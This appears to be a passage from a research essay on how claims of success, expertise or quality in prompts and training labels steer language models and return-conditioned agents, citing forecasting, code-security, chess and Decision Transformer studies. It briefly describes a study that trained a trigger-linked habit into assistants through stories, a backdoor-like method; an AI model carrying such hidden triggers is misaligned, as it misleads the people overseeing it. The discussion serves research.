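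Any other definition of success is a proxy. Write $Q$ for the true average return after each action, $\tilde{Q}$ for the chance of meeting the proxy, and $I$ and $\tilde{I}$ for the action-influence under each. Russo's formula compares the expected gain at a single choice:

$$\frac{\text{gain from the proxy}}{\text{gain from faithful labels}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{I}}{I}} \times \text{Corr}(Q, \tilde{Q})$$

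The formula follows from the reweighting rule. Conditioning on the proxy multiplies each action's probability by $\tilde{Q}$ divided by its average, so the gain is the covariance of $Q$ and $\tilde{Q}$ divided by the average of $\tilde{Q}$. With faithful labels, the gain is the variance of $Q$ divided by the average of $Q$. The ratio of the two gains simplifies to the formula.

For the steady action and the long shot, the action-influence is 0.96 with faithful labels and 1 with the proxy "earned exactly 1", and the correlation is −1. The ratio is therefore −1.02. There is a gain of 0.48 with faithful labels and a loss of 0.49 with the proxy.

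A proxy can also do better than faithful labels if it separates good actions from bad ones more sharply. Russo illustrates this with a choice among 100 slot machines that pay between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 and often pay close to 0 or 1. The other averages 0.9 and usually pays close to that. The behavior policy picks machines uniformly, and success means a payout above some threshold.

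Russo finds that raising the threshold helps at first and then hurts. We can calculate why from the payout distributions. The table compares the special machine with an ordinary one from the middle of Russo's range.

| Threshold | Special machine exceeds it | Ordinary machine exceeds it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 92% | 30% | 3.1 |
| 0.90 | 58% | 20% | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 25% | 14% | 1.7 |
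| 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2 |

Faithful labels would favor the special machine by 0.9 to 0.5, a ratio of 1.8, and a threshold of 0.8 does considerably better than that. With a threshold above about 0.97, the ratio falls below 1 and conditioning steers the agent away from the best machine, because an erratic machine pays 0.99 more often than a reliably good one. The best threshold is one that good choices usually reach and poor choices usually don't. An agent's designer can look for it by testing, but a person who writes "this is the best answer ever written" in a prompt is setting a threshold near the top of the range without checking what kinds of answers score that high.

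### What one great result reveals about skill

A standard calculation shows how little a single outstanding result reveals. Suppose that a result is the sum of skill and luck, which are independent and follow bell curves, and that luck has twice the standard deviation of skill. Measure everything in standard deviations of skill. The expected skill behind a result $x$ units above average is

$$x \times \frac{1^2}{1^2 + 2^2} = \frac{x}{5}$$

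A result 3 units above average therefore implies skill only 0.6 units above average, and the other 2.4 units are luck. Even a result 10 units above average implies skill only 2 units above average.

A track record is much more informative than a single result. Averaging 16 independent results reduces the standard deviation of luck from 2 to 0.5, so an average of 3 units above the norm implies skill of 3/(1 + 0.25) = 2.4. By this arithmetic, "written by someone whose last sixteen forecasts did well" is a better condition than "this forecast did spectacularly well", if the statement is true.

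In this model, a better result always indicates more skill because luck varies by the same amount for everyone. This fails when some people take more risk than others. Suppose a cautious fund averages 5% a year with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a reckless one averages 0% with a standard deviation of 20. A return of about 10% is almost three times as likely to come from the cautious fund. A return of about 30% is more than 20,000 times as likely to come from the reckless one, so anyone who copies a fund because it returned 30% is almost certainly copying the worse investor.

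### Where luck enters text

When a fixed rule checks a proof, no outside randomness affects the verdict, so Paster and colleagues' condition holds automatically. Luck matters when the verdict on a text depends on something the writer neither controlled nor knew.

Forecasts are the clearest case. Researchers usually grade them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so a perfect score is 0. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A third of the people writing about it forecast 70%, a third forecast 100%, and a third forecast 0%. The honest forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, but only the two extreme forecasts can ever score a perfect 0. A writer who imitates the forecasts that proved exactly right will therefore say 100% with probability 0.7 and 0% with probability 0.3. That writer's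 expected score is 0.42, which is twice that of the honest forecast and slightly worse than the 0.40 of the original mix of writers.

Investment advice works the same way. The stock tips that people later celebrate are mostly concentrated bets that paid off, because advice to hold a broad index fund seldom makes anyone famous. A base model continuing a document introduced as "the tip that made its readers rich" should therefore predict a concentrated bet.

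Guessed answers are a subtler case, because the answer key is fixed but effectively random to a writer who does not know the answer. On an exam with four options per question, where a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and a blank earns 0, guessing loses half a point on average. But a blank is never a correct answer, so someone who imitates correct answers will never leave a question blank. For the same reason, conditioning a model on "the answer below is correct" steers it away from writing "I don't know", even when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

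Luck also affects an agent that uses tools, because the agent doesn't choose what a search engine or program returns. Suppose a search tool is right 80% of the time, and an agent that checks a second source ends up right 95% of the time. The behavior policy checks in half of its episodes. In the successful episodes without a check, the tool was always right, so it looks perfectly reliable. Conditioning on success raises the rate of checking only from 50% to 54%. If success also requires finishing quickly, and checking takes too long, the conditioned agent never checks. Its answers are then right 80% of the time, down from 87.5% under the behavior policy.

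All of this assumes that the model has learned what tends to accompany success and acts on it. It takes experiments to tell whether a sentence in a prompt makes a real model do so, and researchers have come closest to measuring this in forecasting.

### Tests of prompts on forecasting accuracy

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts in a preregistered study of four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events that were settled in December 2024, after their training data ended. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and each of the other 37 changed or added one thing. One gave the model the persona of a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

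| Prompt | Average distance of forecasts from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.4 points | (baseline) |
| Superforecaster persona | 17.1 points | −0.001 |
| Reason step by step | 17.2 points | −0.011 |
| Start from the base rate | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
| "Out of 100 similar cases" | 15.2 points | −0.014 |
| Update a prior by Bayes' rule | 19.9 points | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, then select | 17.5 points | +0.033 |

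A negative change means better accuracy. In the main analysis, only the two prompts at the bottom of the table differed reliably from the control, and both reduced accuracy. The two prompts about past frequencies did better than the control in a simpler secondary analysis, which ignored differences between questions and models.

The persona made forecasts bolder but no more accurate. So it did not act like a condition on success, and the boldness is what we would expect from the luck argument. But asking for step-by-step reasoning moved forecasts just as far from 50% and, if anything, improved them, so bolder forecasts alone don't show that a model is imitating lucky writers. The standard error was about 0.005, so the persona could also have improved or worsened the score by 0.01 without the experiment detecting it.

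In a second study with the same questions, Schoenegger and colleagues added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tested 18 longer prompts. A detailed superforecaster persona changed the score by −0.002. The only reliable effect was again harmful, an increase of 0.023 from a prompt that human superforecasters had written.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared a persona prompt, which describes the forecaster, with a prompt closer to a claim that the forecast succeeded. The persona prompt told the model that it was a superforecaster and walked it through base rates and opposing arguments. The other prompt asked for a film script, set the day after the question was settled, in which two famous forecasters look back on their prediction. It described the forecasters' models as "NEVER wrong on any topic", wording Lu added because without it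 the language models sometimes wrote scenes in which the experts lamented a mistake. Both prompts included the same news summaries.

On the main set of 334 questions, 11 of the 12 models scored worse with the script. OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199, and DeepSeek-V3 from 0.180 to 0.269, which is worse than answering 50% every time. On a further 130 questions, for which Lu had collected the news in advance, 10 of the 12 models scored worse, though o3 worsened by only 0.017.

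So making a model write about infallible forecasters does not make it an infallible forecaster. But the claim of infallibility may not be what made the forecasts worse. The script prompt also asked for fiction, limited the answer to 150 words and dropped the advice about base rates, and any of these changes could have hurt. Some of the errors also don't fit the luck argument, which predicts overconfidence. With the script prompt, the two Claude models assigned a probability of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time, so they were very underconfident.

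The evidence from 2026 is even less direct. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that a template beginning "You are an expert superforecaster" scored 65.3, while the system's own prompt scored 70.6 (higher is better). The two prompts differ throughout, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the persona.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, to predict the results of economics experiments from their published plans. Two alternative prompts, one about comparable studies and one about a mixture of scenarios, made little difference, though neither contained a persona or a claim of success. Vivalt's results also show how much a single outcome can depend on luck. Where the studies reported standard errors, about two fifths of Astra's squared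 error came from chance in the studies' own samples, which no forecaster could have predicted.

Most of the tests of personas and scripts used models from 2024 and early 2025, and models have become better at forecasting since. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reports that the best systems probably now match superforecasters, the people the persona is meant to make them imitate.

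None of these experiments isolates the effect of claiming that the forecast itself came true, and none covers investment advice or unreliable tools. Researchers could test the effect directly with little effort by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same questions with and without the added sentence "The forecast below proved exactly right", then recording the Brier score and each forecast's distance from 50%. If the models imitate lucky forecasters, their forecasts should move toward 0% and 100% and their scores should get worse, most of all on questions whose answers nobody could have known.

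## What a claim of success tells the model about the writer

A base model continues documents, so a claim of success in a document works as evidence about its writer. Anybody can type "The forecast below proved exactly right" above any forecast. How much that sentence should change the model's predictions depends on who tends to type it.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model can infer properties of the likely author of the text so far, and that these properties then shape what it generates. Training a model to predict text encourages this because people are consistent. As *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains, a speaker's values and style carry over from one document to the next, so inferring them makes the speaker's text easier to predict. Competence also carries over, so a programmer who got the first function in a file wrong will probably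 get the third wrong. A good predictor will therefore predict more mistakes after seeing one, even if it could have written the function correctly.

### What a claim is worth

Let $E$ mean that the writer is an expert and $c$ that the text contains a certain claim. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an expert after reading the claim:

$$P(E \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid E)\,P(E)}{P(c \mid E)\,P(E) + P(c \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)}$$

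Suppose 10% of writers are experts, and that 20% of experts and 15% of everyone else claim expertise. A claim of expertise then raises the probability that the writer is an expert from 10% to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.135), or about 13%. The claim is very weak evidence because non-experts make it almost as often as experts do.

If the text has, instead of the claim, a label that 60% of experts carry but only 1% of others do, such as a byline in a journal that checks credentials, the probability that the writer is an expert rises to 87%. If the text also contains a visible error of a kind that experts make a tenth as often as others, the probability falls to 40%.

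The odds show why. They start at 1 to 9, and each piece of evidence multiplies them by how many times more often experts produce it. The claim multiplies them by 1.33, the label by 60, and the error by 0.1. (Multiplying in this way assumes that a labeled expert errs as often as an unlabeled one, and likewise for non-experts.)

A base model that continues in kind will write like an expert only as often as it expects an expert. If experts answer correctly 90% of the time and others 30%, its accuracy follows:

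| Evidence in the text | Probability of an expert | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 36% |
| Claim of expertise | 13% | 38% |
| Claim, then a visible error | 1.5% | 31% |
| Reliable label | 87% | 82% |
| Reliable label, then a visible error | 40% | 54% |

A claim of expertise can even be evidence against it. If only 5% of experts claim expertise, compared with 15% of other writers, the claim lowers the probability that the writer is an expert to under 4%.

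The rest of the text is also evidence about the writer, and there is usually much more of it. If each line of a mediocre draft is 5% more likely to come from a non-expert than from an expert, six lines are enough to cancel the claim of expertise, while the label takes 84. A claim of expertise at the top of a long, mediocre document should therefore have almost no effect by the end.

### Buggy code and requests for correct code

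OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tested a prediction of this kind on Codex, a model trained on public code. The researchers wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 short programming problems, using off-by-one errors or one-character typos. They then gave Codex other problems, each preceded by three examples that were either all correct or all buggy.

Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with the size of the model. An instruction to write correct code "even if the previous code contains bugs" helped only a little. The widening gap suggests that larger models are better at picking up the quality of the surrounding code and matching it. If the examples had merely confused the models, the larger ones might have coped better. Copying doesn't easily explain the result either, because the examples solved different problems from the one Codex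 was given.

The researchers also considered whether the model made errors because buggy prompts were out of distribution (unlike anything common in the training data). They thought this was unlikely to matter much, since public code contains many similar bugs.

Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, varied the evidence about the writer more directly. They asked GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, to finish a function that removes an email address from a database. They counted the suggestions open to SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip database commands into an ordinary input field. These are nine of their 17 prompts:

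| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Names a famous programmer as the author | 4 of 25 |
| Names Pearce as the author | 11 of 24 |
| Adds the note "fixed sql injection vulnerability" | 12 of 25 |
| Asks for code "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
| Rewords a comment without changing its meaning | 10 of 25 |
| Misspells words throughout the file | 13 of 23 |
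| Adds a secure database function | 0 of 18 |
| Adds a vulnerable database function | 17 of 18 |

Changing the author name moved the number of vulnerable suggestions in the expected direction, and Pearce and colleagues had predicted that the famous name would help. But a harmless rewording added four vulnerable suggestions, so a change of two or five after a new name could easily be noise. Pearce and colleagues warn that their samples may be too small for statistical conclusions.

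The note about a fixed vulnerability is the closest thing in the table to a success claim, and it did not help. This row is poor evidence for any theory, because one could explain the result by saying that people write such notes in projects that have had security trouble, but if the note had helped, one could just as easily have said that careful people write them.

The differences in the last two rows are far too large to be chance, but they have two possible explanations. Copilot may have inferred that the programmer was careful or careless, or it may have copied the nearest example of a database query. The misspellings distinguish these explanations better, because a misspelled comment contains no insecure query to copy. With misspellings, the count rose to 13 of 23, which supports the first explanation, but with so many variations tested, one gap of that size could be chance.

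### Newer tests with better controls

Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, ran a much larger test on recent post-trained models, including GPT-5.4. They built 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. In each task, the model rewrites a missing piece of code, tests check that it works, and a real exploit is then run against it. When six models saw only the file to be completed, 12.6% of their attempts worked and were secure, and 44.3% worked but were vulnerable to the exploit.

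In a test with three of the models, adding one insecure example from the same project raised the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points, even though the prompt also included the project's own safeguards. Irrelevant code of the same length raised the share by 0.6 points, so prompt length does not explain the effect. Bad examples therefore still affect models' code after five years of progress.

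A general reminder to write secure code increased the share of secure programs by only 1.3 points and caused slightly more programs to fail their ordinary tests. Giving the model the safeguards relevant to the task and the path an attacker's input would take increased that share by 12.2 points.

Yu and colleagues also added security-related code from an unrelated project to the prompt, which changed the rate of secure code by only 0.3 points. If the models were mainly inferring what kind of person was writing, this code should have helped, because it looks like the work of a security-minded programmer. The small effect suggests that these models use nearby code mostly as a pattern to follow or as information about the project. About a fifth of the exploitable programs closely resembled an insecure example in the prompt.

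Other studies leave the same ambiguity or introduce a new one. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) placed a bug inside the function the model had to finish. Success rates fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3%. But the model then had to work around the bug as well as avoid adding new ones, which makes the task harder for any programmer.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models the code leading up to lines where Java programmers had made mistakes. Of the models' mistakes, 44% matched the historical bug exactly, and for GPT-4o, 83% did. Exact matches suggest that the models were reproducing memorized code more than guessing that the author was careless.

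Good examples don't always help either. In *SoK* (2025), models that saw repaired versions of vulnerable functions reproduced vulnerabilities at least as often as models that saw the originals.

### A chess model that underrated its player

Chess allows a cleaner test because skill is rated numerically and researchers can look for that rating inside the network. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small language models on 16 million online games. The transcripts contained only moves, so a model could learn a player's strength only from the player's moves.

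The models learned to represent player skill. A linear classifier using the larger model's activations could distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same kind of classifier on an untrained network.

Karvonen then had the model play 5,000 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at its weakest setting. The model won 69.6% of the time from the normal starting position, counting a draw as half a win. It won only 16.7% of the time in another 5,000 games that began with 20 random moves. Random moves resemble those of terrible players, so a model that infers skill from moves would infer low skill here, and the classifier rated 99.4% of such games as low-skill.

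Karvonen then changed the model's estimate of player skill directly, by averaging its activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and adding the difference to the network as it played. The win rate after random openings rose from 16.7% to 43.2%, which reversed half of the drop caused by the random moves and showed that the model could already play better from those positions.

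The other half of the loss may have come about because the positions were strange or the adjustment was crude. Karvonen also reports the best result from a search over settings, so the gain may be somewhat inflated. Still, subtracting the same kind of difference cut the win rate in normal games to 11.9%, while nearly all of the model's moves remained legal. This is good evidence that the network's estimate of skill affects how well it plays.

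Raising the estimate in normal games helped much less, from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that the average player in the training data, rated 1690, was already stronger than the model, so the model had little to gain from imitating a stronger one. The adjustment could only restore ability that a low estimate had suppressed.

Karvonen changed the estimate directly inside the network, but a person writing a prompt can only influence it with evidence, and twenty bad moves are a lot of evidence of low skill. By the earlier arithmetic, someone who wants better work from a base model should remove the mistakes from the text before adding any praise to it.

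### Labels that were true in training

Prompts could carry stronger evidence if developers reliably labeled the training data. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* proposes labeling Codex's training code by quality, then conditioning on the "high quality" label when people use the model.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained models this way from the start. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes the procedure. An automatic scorer grades each sentence or line of the training text. Segments that reach a threshold get a marker meaning "good", and the rest get one meaning "bad". To generate text, the user starts with the good marker, and the software stops the model from producing the bad one.

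The three tasks were avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information, and following Python's style rules. Of the five training methods Korbak and colleagues compared, conditioning on the markers gave the best trade-off between satisfying these preferences and keeping the model's abilities. Models that learned from the scores throughout pretraining also satisfied the preferences much better than models that first learned from unlabeled text and got feedback later.

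These markers, like an agent's return labels, came from a program, so they can be better evidence of quality than a writer's own claim, even if the scorer is imperfect. Suppose the scorer passes 90% of good text and 10% of bad text, and only a tenth of all text is good. The marker then raises the probability of good text from 10% to 50%, whereas the claim of expertise raised the probability of an expert to 13%. In the Python task, the model could also produce a new good marker before every line, so the marker's influence did not fade as the program grew longer.

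These results are encouraging about labels, but politeness and tidy formatting, like topic, are much easier to foresee than correctness.

A true label can elicit either competent or incompetent behavior. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* examines a one-layer Decision Transformer that crosses a grid with moving obstacles, earning up to 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for hitting an obstacle or wall. With a target return of 0.9, the agent avoids the obstacles and reaches the goal. With a target of −1, it stops avoiding obstacles and stays out of the goal square. The network can produce both behaviors, and the label selects between them because it matched the outcome in every training episode.

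A label can also name a text's source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers trained models with each document's web address placed before its text, then removed the addresses in a final phase so that the models would work without them. These models needed up to a third less training to reach the same performance, and adding a suitable address to the prompt improved their results further. An address is harder to fake than a claim of quality, because the text in the training data came from that site.

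*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that training with web addresses let a model match, after 60 billion tokens, the results of ordinary training on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference to the speed of learning. Perhaps a model can already infer quality and topic from a few lines of text, while an address also identifies the publisher. These results concern learning speed, which is separate from whether a score can steer a model after training, as it did for Korbak and colleagues.

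Training with labels also has a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages with controlled hidden properties. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring those properties from a short, unlabeled prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer. When a label always supplies the answer, training does less to teach the model to infer it from the text.

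Written feedback is partly like a score and partly like a writer's own claim of success. Praise in a prompt is more informative to the feedback-trained model in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* than to an ordinary model, because the praise in its training data came from a critic who had read the answer. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of a related danger, that models that learn to revise their answers after criticism may learn to follow any criticism, even when it is wrong.

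### Do post-trained models still infer a writer?

A serious objection to applying any of this to post-trained models is that post-training teaches the model to write as one particular character, a helpful assistant, so it does not have to infer who is writing the answer.

The objection is stronger in a chat, because the user makes the claim but the assistant writes the answer. A well-trained assistant should be able to read a novice's broken code and reply with good code.

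Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, accept the premise but draw a different conclusion. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, the model still infers and plays characters after post-training, and new evidence could change what kind of character it takes the Assistant to be.

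*Story Imprinting* (2026) supports them. It further trained assistants on third-person stories about human characters that never mentioned the assistant. In one set of stories, helpful and friendly characters talked about crows in response to a trigger, and the assistant picked up the habit. The network apparently still treats the Assistant as similar to the people in its training text. But further training influences a model much more strongly than a sentence in a prompt does.

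Role-play gives some support to the objection. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) placed models in scenes from books and scripts and compared each character's decisions with those the same model made without the persona. In three choices out of four, the model's default was already something the character might do. Where the two differed, the default was more cautious. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the persona determines who the character is, but how far the character will go depends on the model. An expert persona might likewise change an answer's voice more than its substance, which persona benchmarks test directly.

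A model can also infer something about a writer without acting on it. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) could tell from the activations of six models whether a user sharing work wanted recognition or an evaluation. Base models also contained this information. But by default, three of the six models failed to give the kind of response the user wanted.

The evidence is mixed on whether earlier mistakes, the user's or the model's own, lead a model to make more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long, multi-turn tasks and found that they made more mistakes after seeing their own past mistakes, even in a chat format. Larger models were just as susceptible. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong.

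Reasoning does not fully solve this problem. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models saw a wrong draft before solving an arithmetic puzzle. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse with the draft than without it, even when it had explicitly judged the draft incorrect. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than they had without a draft. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) similarly reports that large models were almost perfect at spotting irrelevant thoughts but struggled to recover when researchers inserted the same thoughts into the models' own reasoning.

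Some of this is copying. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven models answered difficult multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers in the conversation. More than 75% of their errors repeated one of those answers. If the models had merely inferred that the writer was incompetent, their errors would have been spread over all the wrong options.

On balance, post-trained models remain sensitive to bad work in their context, but inference about the writer probably explains less of that sensitivity than it does in a base model. Copying explains some of it, and reasoning can remove some. Inference about the writer may explain even less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. In an online discussion of *the persona selection model*, one reader says it is especially important to ask whether models will remain persona-like as that training grows.

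## Asking for results beyond the training data

A label can elicit a behavior only if the two appeared together in the training data. People nevertheless give agents target returns that no logged episode reached, and ask language models for work better than any human has written. The training data do not determine how a network responds to such requests.

### Why training leaves the answer open

If no logged episode earned a return of 100, the training loss does not depend on what the network does when given a target of 100. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the training objective does not constrain behavior at target returns far above those in the data.

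Suppose a vehicle's throttle runs from 0 to 1. In the log, a throttle of $x$ always earned $100x$ points, but nobody set it above 0.6. A network could learn to set the throttle to the target score divided by 100. It could also learn the same rule capped at 0.6, or a rule that rises to 0.6 and then falls at the same rate. All three rules fit the log perfectly, but given a target of 100, they set the throttle to 1, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. The log also doesn't show whether full throttle would earn 100 points or wreck the vehicle.

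Trouble starts before the target leaves the data altogether. The bound in the discussion of luck assumed unlimited data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a second theorem for a network that has learned imperfectly. Let $\pi_f$ be the policy that exact conditioning would give, $\hat{\pi}_f$ the policy of the trained network, and $J$ the average return. Then

$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat{\pi}_f) \le \frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}$$

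As before, episodes last $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. $L$ is the network's average prediction error over the states and returns in the data, measured as a KL divergence. $C$ limits how much more often the ideal policy visits any state than the behavior policy did. $\alpha$ is return coverage, which here means that from every state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the behavior policy's continuations must earn exactly what remains of the target.

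With ten steps, $C = 1$ and a very small error of $L = 0.00005$, the bound is $1/\alpha$. If half of all continuations earn the target, the network loses at most 2 points out of a possible 10. If a tenth do, the bound is 10, which rules nothing out because the network can't lose more than that anyway. Coverage matters this much because $L$ weights each return by how often it occurs, so a network can be badly wrong about returns that make up 1% of the data and still have a low average error.

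### A target that takes ten billion episodes to learn

Rare targets cause problems even in deterministic tasks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct one in which the agent first chooses between two branches. On the good branch, the right action earns 1 point per step, but the behavior policy takes it only a tenth of the time. On the poor branch, the right action earns half a point, and the behavior policy takes it half the time. After a wrong action, the agent earns nothing more.

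Earning $k$ points on the good branch takes $k$ right actions, with a probability proportional to $0.1^k$. On the poor branch it takes $2k$ right actions, with a probability proportional to $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. A target of 5 points therefore multiplies the odds of the poor branch over the good one by $2.5^5$, or about 98. A target of 9 multiplies them by about 3,800, so asking for more points makes the agent more likely to choose the poor branch.

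This reverses only when the target exceeds $H/2$, the highest return the poor branch can give. Only the good branch can reach such a target, but the behavior policy reaches it in fewer than one episode in $10^{H/2}$. With 20 steps, a useful target therefore requires about ten billion episodes of data.

A method that estimates the value of individual steps avoids this problem. It only needs examples of the right action earning a point on the good branch, which happens a tenth of the times the agent could take that action. From these examples, it can calculate that repeating the action would keep earning points, even if no logged episode repeated it for long.

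Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested the effect with neural networks. Their data came from random walks on a plane that drifted toward the top right, with a goal region in the center. They scored the same walks in three ways, so any difference in performance came from the reward labels. When the reward declined gradually with distance from the goal, return-conditioned agents did well. When only the goal gave reward, they struggled. When a "ring of fire" around the goal subtracted a point per step, almost every walk that reached the goal lost more in the ring than it gained inside, and the agents never learned to earn a positive return.

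### What agents do with targets above their data

In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) gave agents an expert's return as the target, even where the training data came from much weaker policies. On one simulated running robot, where an expert scores 100, the simple network from Emmons and colleagues' *RvS* fell to −0.4, while a Decision Transformer trained on the same data scored 34.5. On a walking robot with better training data, the simple network also tolerated excessive targets.

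The difference between the agents comes from how the target return enters the network. A Decision Transformer receives the return and the state as separate tokens, so it can give an unfamiliar return little weight and still choose sensible actions based on the state. The simple network receives both as one input and can't separate them. To test this explanation, Nguyen and colleagues merged the two tokens in the Decision Transformer, and its performance then also fell quickly once the target return went beyond the range of the data. So when a Decision Transformer's performance levels off, it is probably because the model ignores the target return.

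Nguyen and colleagues produced the same stability through training. They took the best episodes, raised their return labels above any return in the data, and kept the actions unchanged. They also gave high-return episodes more weight. The simple network's score then rose from −0.4 to 40.4. It had learned to respond to any excessive target with the best behavior it had seen, which is sensible but is not extrapolation.

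An agent that disregards unreasonable targets may disregard reasonable ones too. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, varied the target over the full range of scores and compared it with the return the agent achieved. On the running robot, the Decision Transformer's return hardly changed with the target. When it was trained on data from a middling policy, its typical error was 29 points on the 100-point scale. The original Decision Transformer experiments had found a close match on the same robot, so the response evidently depends on details of data and training. Yang and Zhang reduced the error to 12 points by adding an estimate of action values and penalizing the network whenever a higher target led to a worse action.

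A good score after a high target is thus weak evidence that the target did anything. One has to try a low target too.

Agents sometimes outperform their training data, as the original Decision Transformer did on the Atari game Seaquest. In *Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models* (2024), a four-legged robot controller given a target outside its training range got more reward than it did without a target, and came close to the baseline controller. But many more of its runs ended early, because the large target made its actions too extreme.

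In *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025), researchers removed the best actions from a small dataset, leaving only actions on either side of the gap. A Decision Transformer could not find the missing actions, but two methods that adjusted actions using a value estimate could. These methods extrapolated using a model of what makes actions good, which a Decision Transformer does not gain when the return requested in its input is raised.

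### Extreme claims change the genre

Unlike an unseen number, an extreme claim such as "She has an IQ of 9000" resembles many sentences in the training data. Such sentences are almost absent from honest writing but common in fiction, parody and advertising. A base model has therefore learned quite well what tends to follow them, and it is rarely expert work.

Nardo's essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* makes this argument with two invented characters. Alice is smart and honest and has an encyclopedia at hand. Jane has an IQ of 9000, a computer of unlimited power and perfect benevolence. Nardo points out that flattery improves answers only if characters who receive the same flattery in the training text give better answers. Alice could appear in a factual document, but Jane almost certainly belongs to a story, and fictional geniuses make foolish mistakes whenever that serves the plot.

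Claiming a high IQ in the prompt can improve a model's answers, while claiming an impossibly high one can make them worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fifth of the relevant documents are fiction, where characters answer correctly half the time regardless of their intelligence. In factual documents, ordinary people are right 65% of the time, and people with a high reported IQ are right 90% of the time. Fiction is twice as likely as factual writing to mention an IQ of 140, and a thousand times as likely to mention one of 9000.

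| Description of the speaker | Probability of fiction | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | 20% | 62% |
| IQ of 140 | 33% | 77% |
| IQ of 9000 | 99.6% | 50% |

Adding that the story is completely true does not fix the prompt. Nardo argues that the assurance is just another sentence in the same document, no more credible than the claim about Jane. If tall tales open with such assurances more often than factual reports do, adding one makes fiction even more likely.

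Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, reach a similar conclusion about requests for research that does not exist yet. Their example is a post titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)". (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) A post with that title could as easily be an April Fools' joke as a real breakthrough. Similarly, because all of the training text comes from the past, a paper dated 2050 was most likely written by somebody today under a false date. The model would then predict what a present-day author imagines, even if it were capable of better work.

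Hubinger and colleagues add that the model may treat a very unlikely text as a prompt that somebody wrote to extract an answer, and may then continue it with more prompt text. They suggest supplying evidence that a hoax would lack, such as news coverage and independent technical reviews, or training the model on text with reliable dates and web addresses.

Little of this has direct experimental support. Nardo offers an argument but no measurements. Hubinger and colleagues ran a few small trials on versions of GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they added the name of the research group ARC and the words "Technical Report", it wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. The added wording clearly changed what kind of document the model wrote, but the promise doesn't show that the report would contain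 a solution.

The trials with future dates were less clear. The model often classified a news article as inauthentic when it was dated after 2022, even though it had classified the same article as authentic with an earlier date. But it could also classify an article as inauthentic when dated 2050 and authentic when dated 2100, and it classified reports of midterm elections as authentic in years without midterms. Hubinger and colleagues also withdrew an example in which a future date had seemed to improve the output, because after further checks they were unsure the effect was real. They are only weakly confident that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

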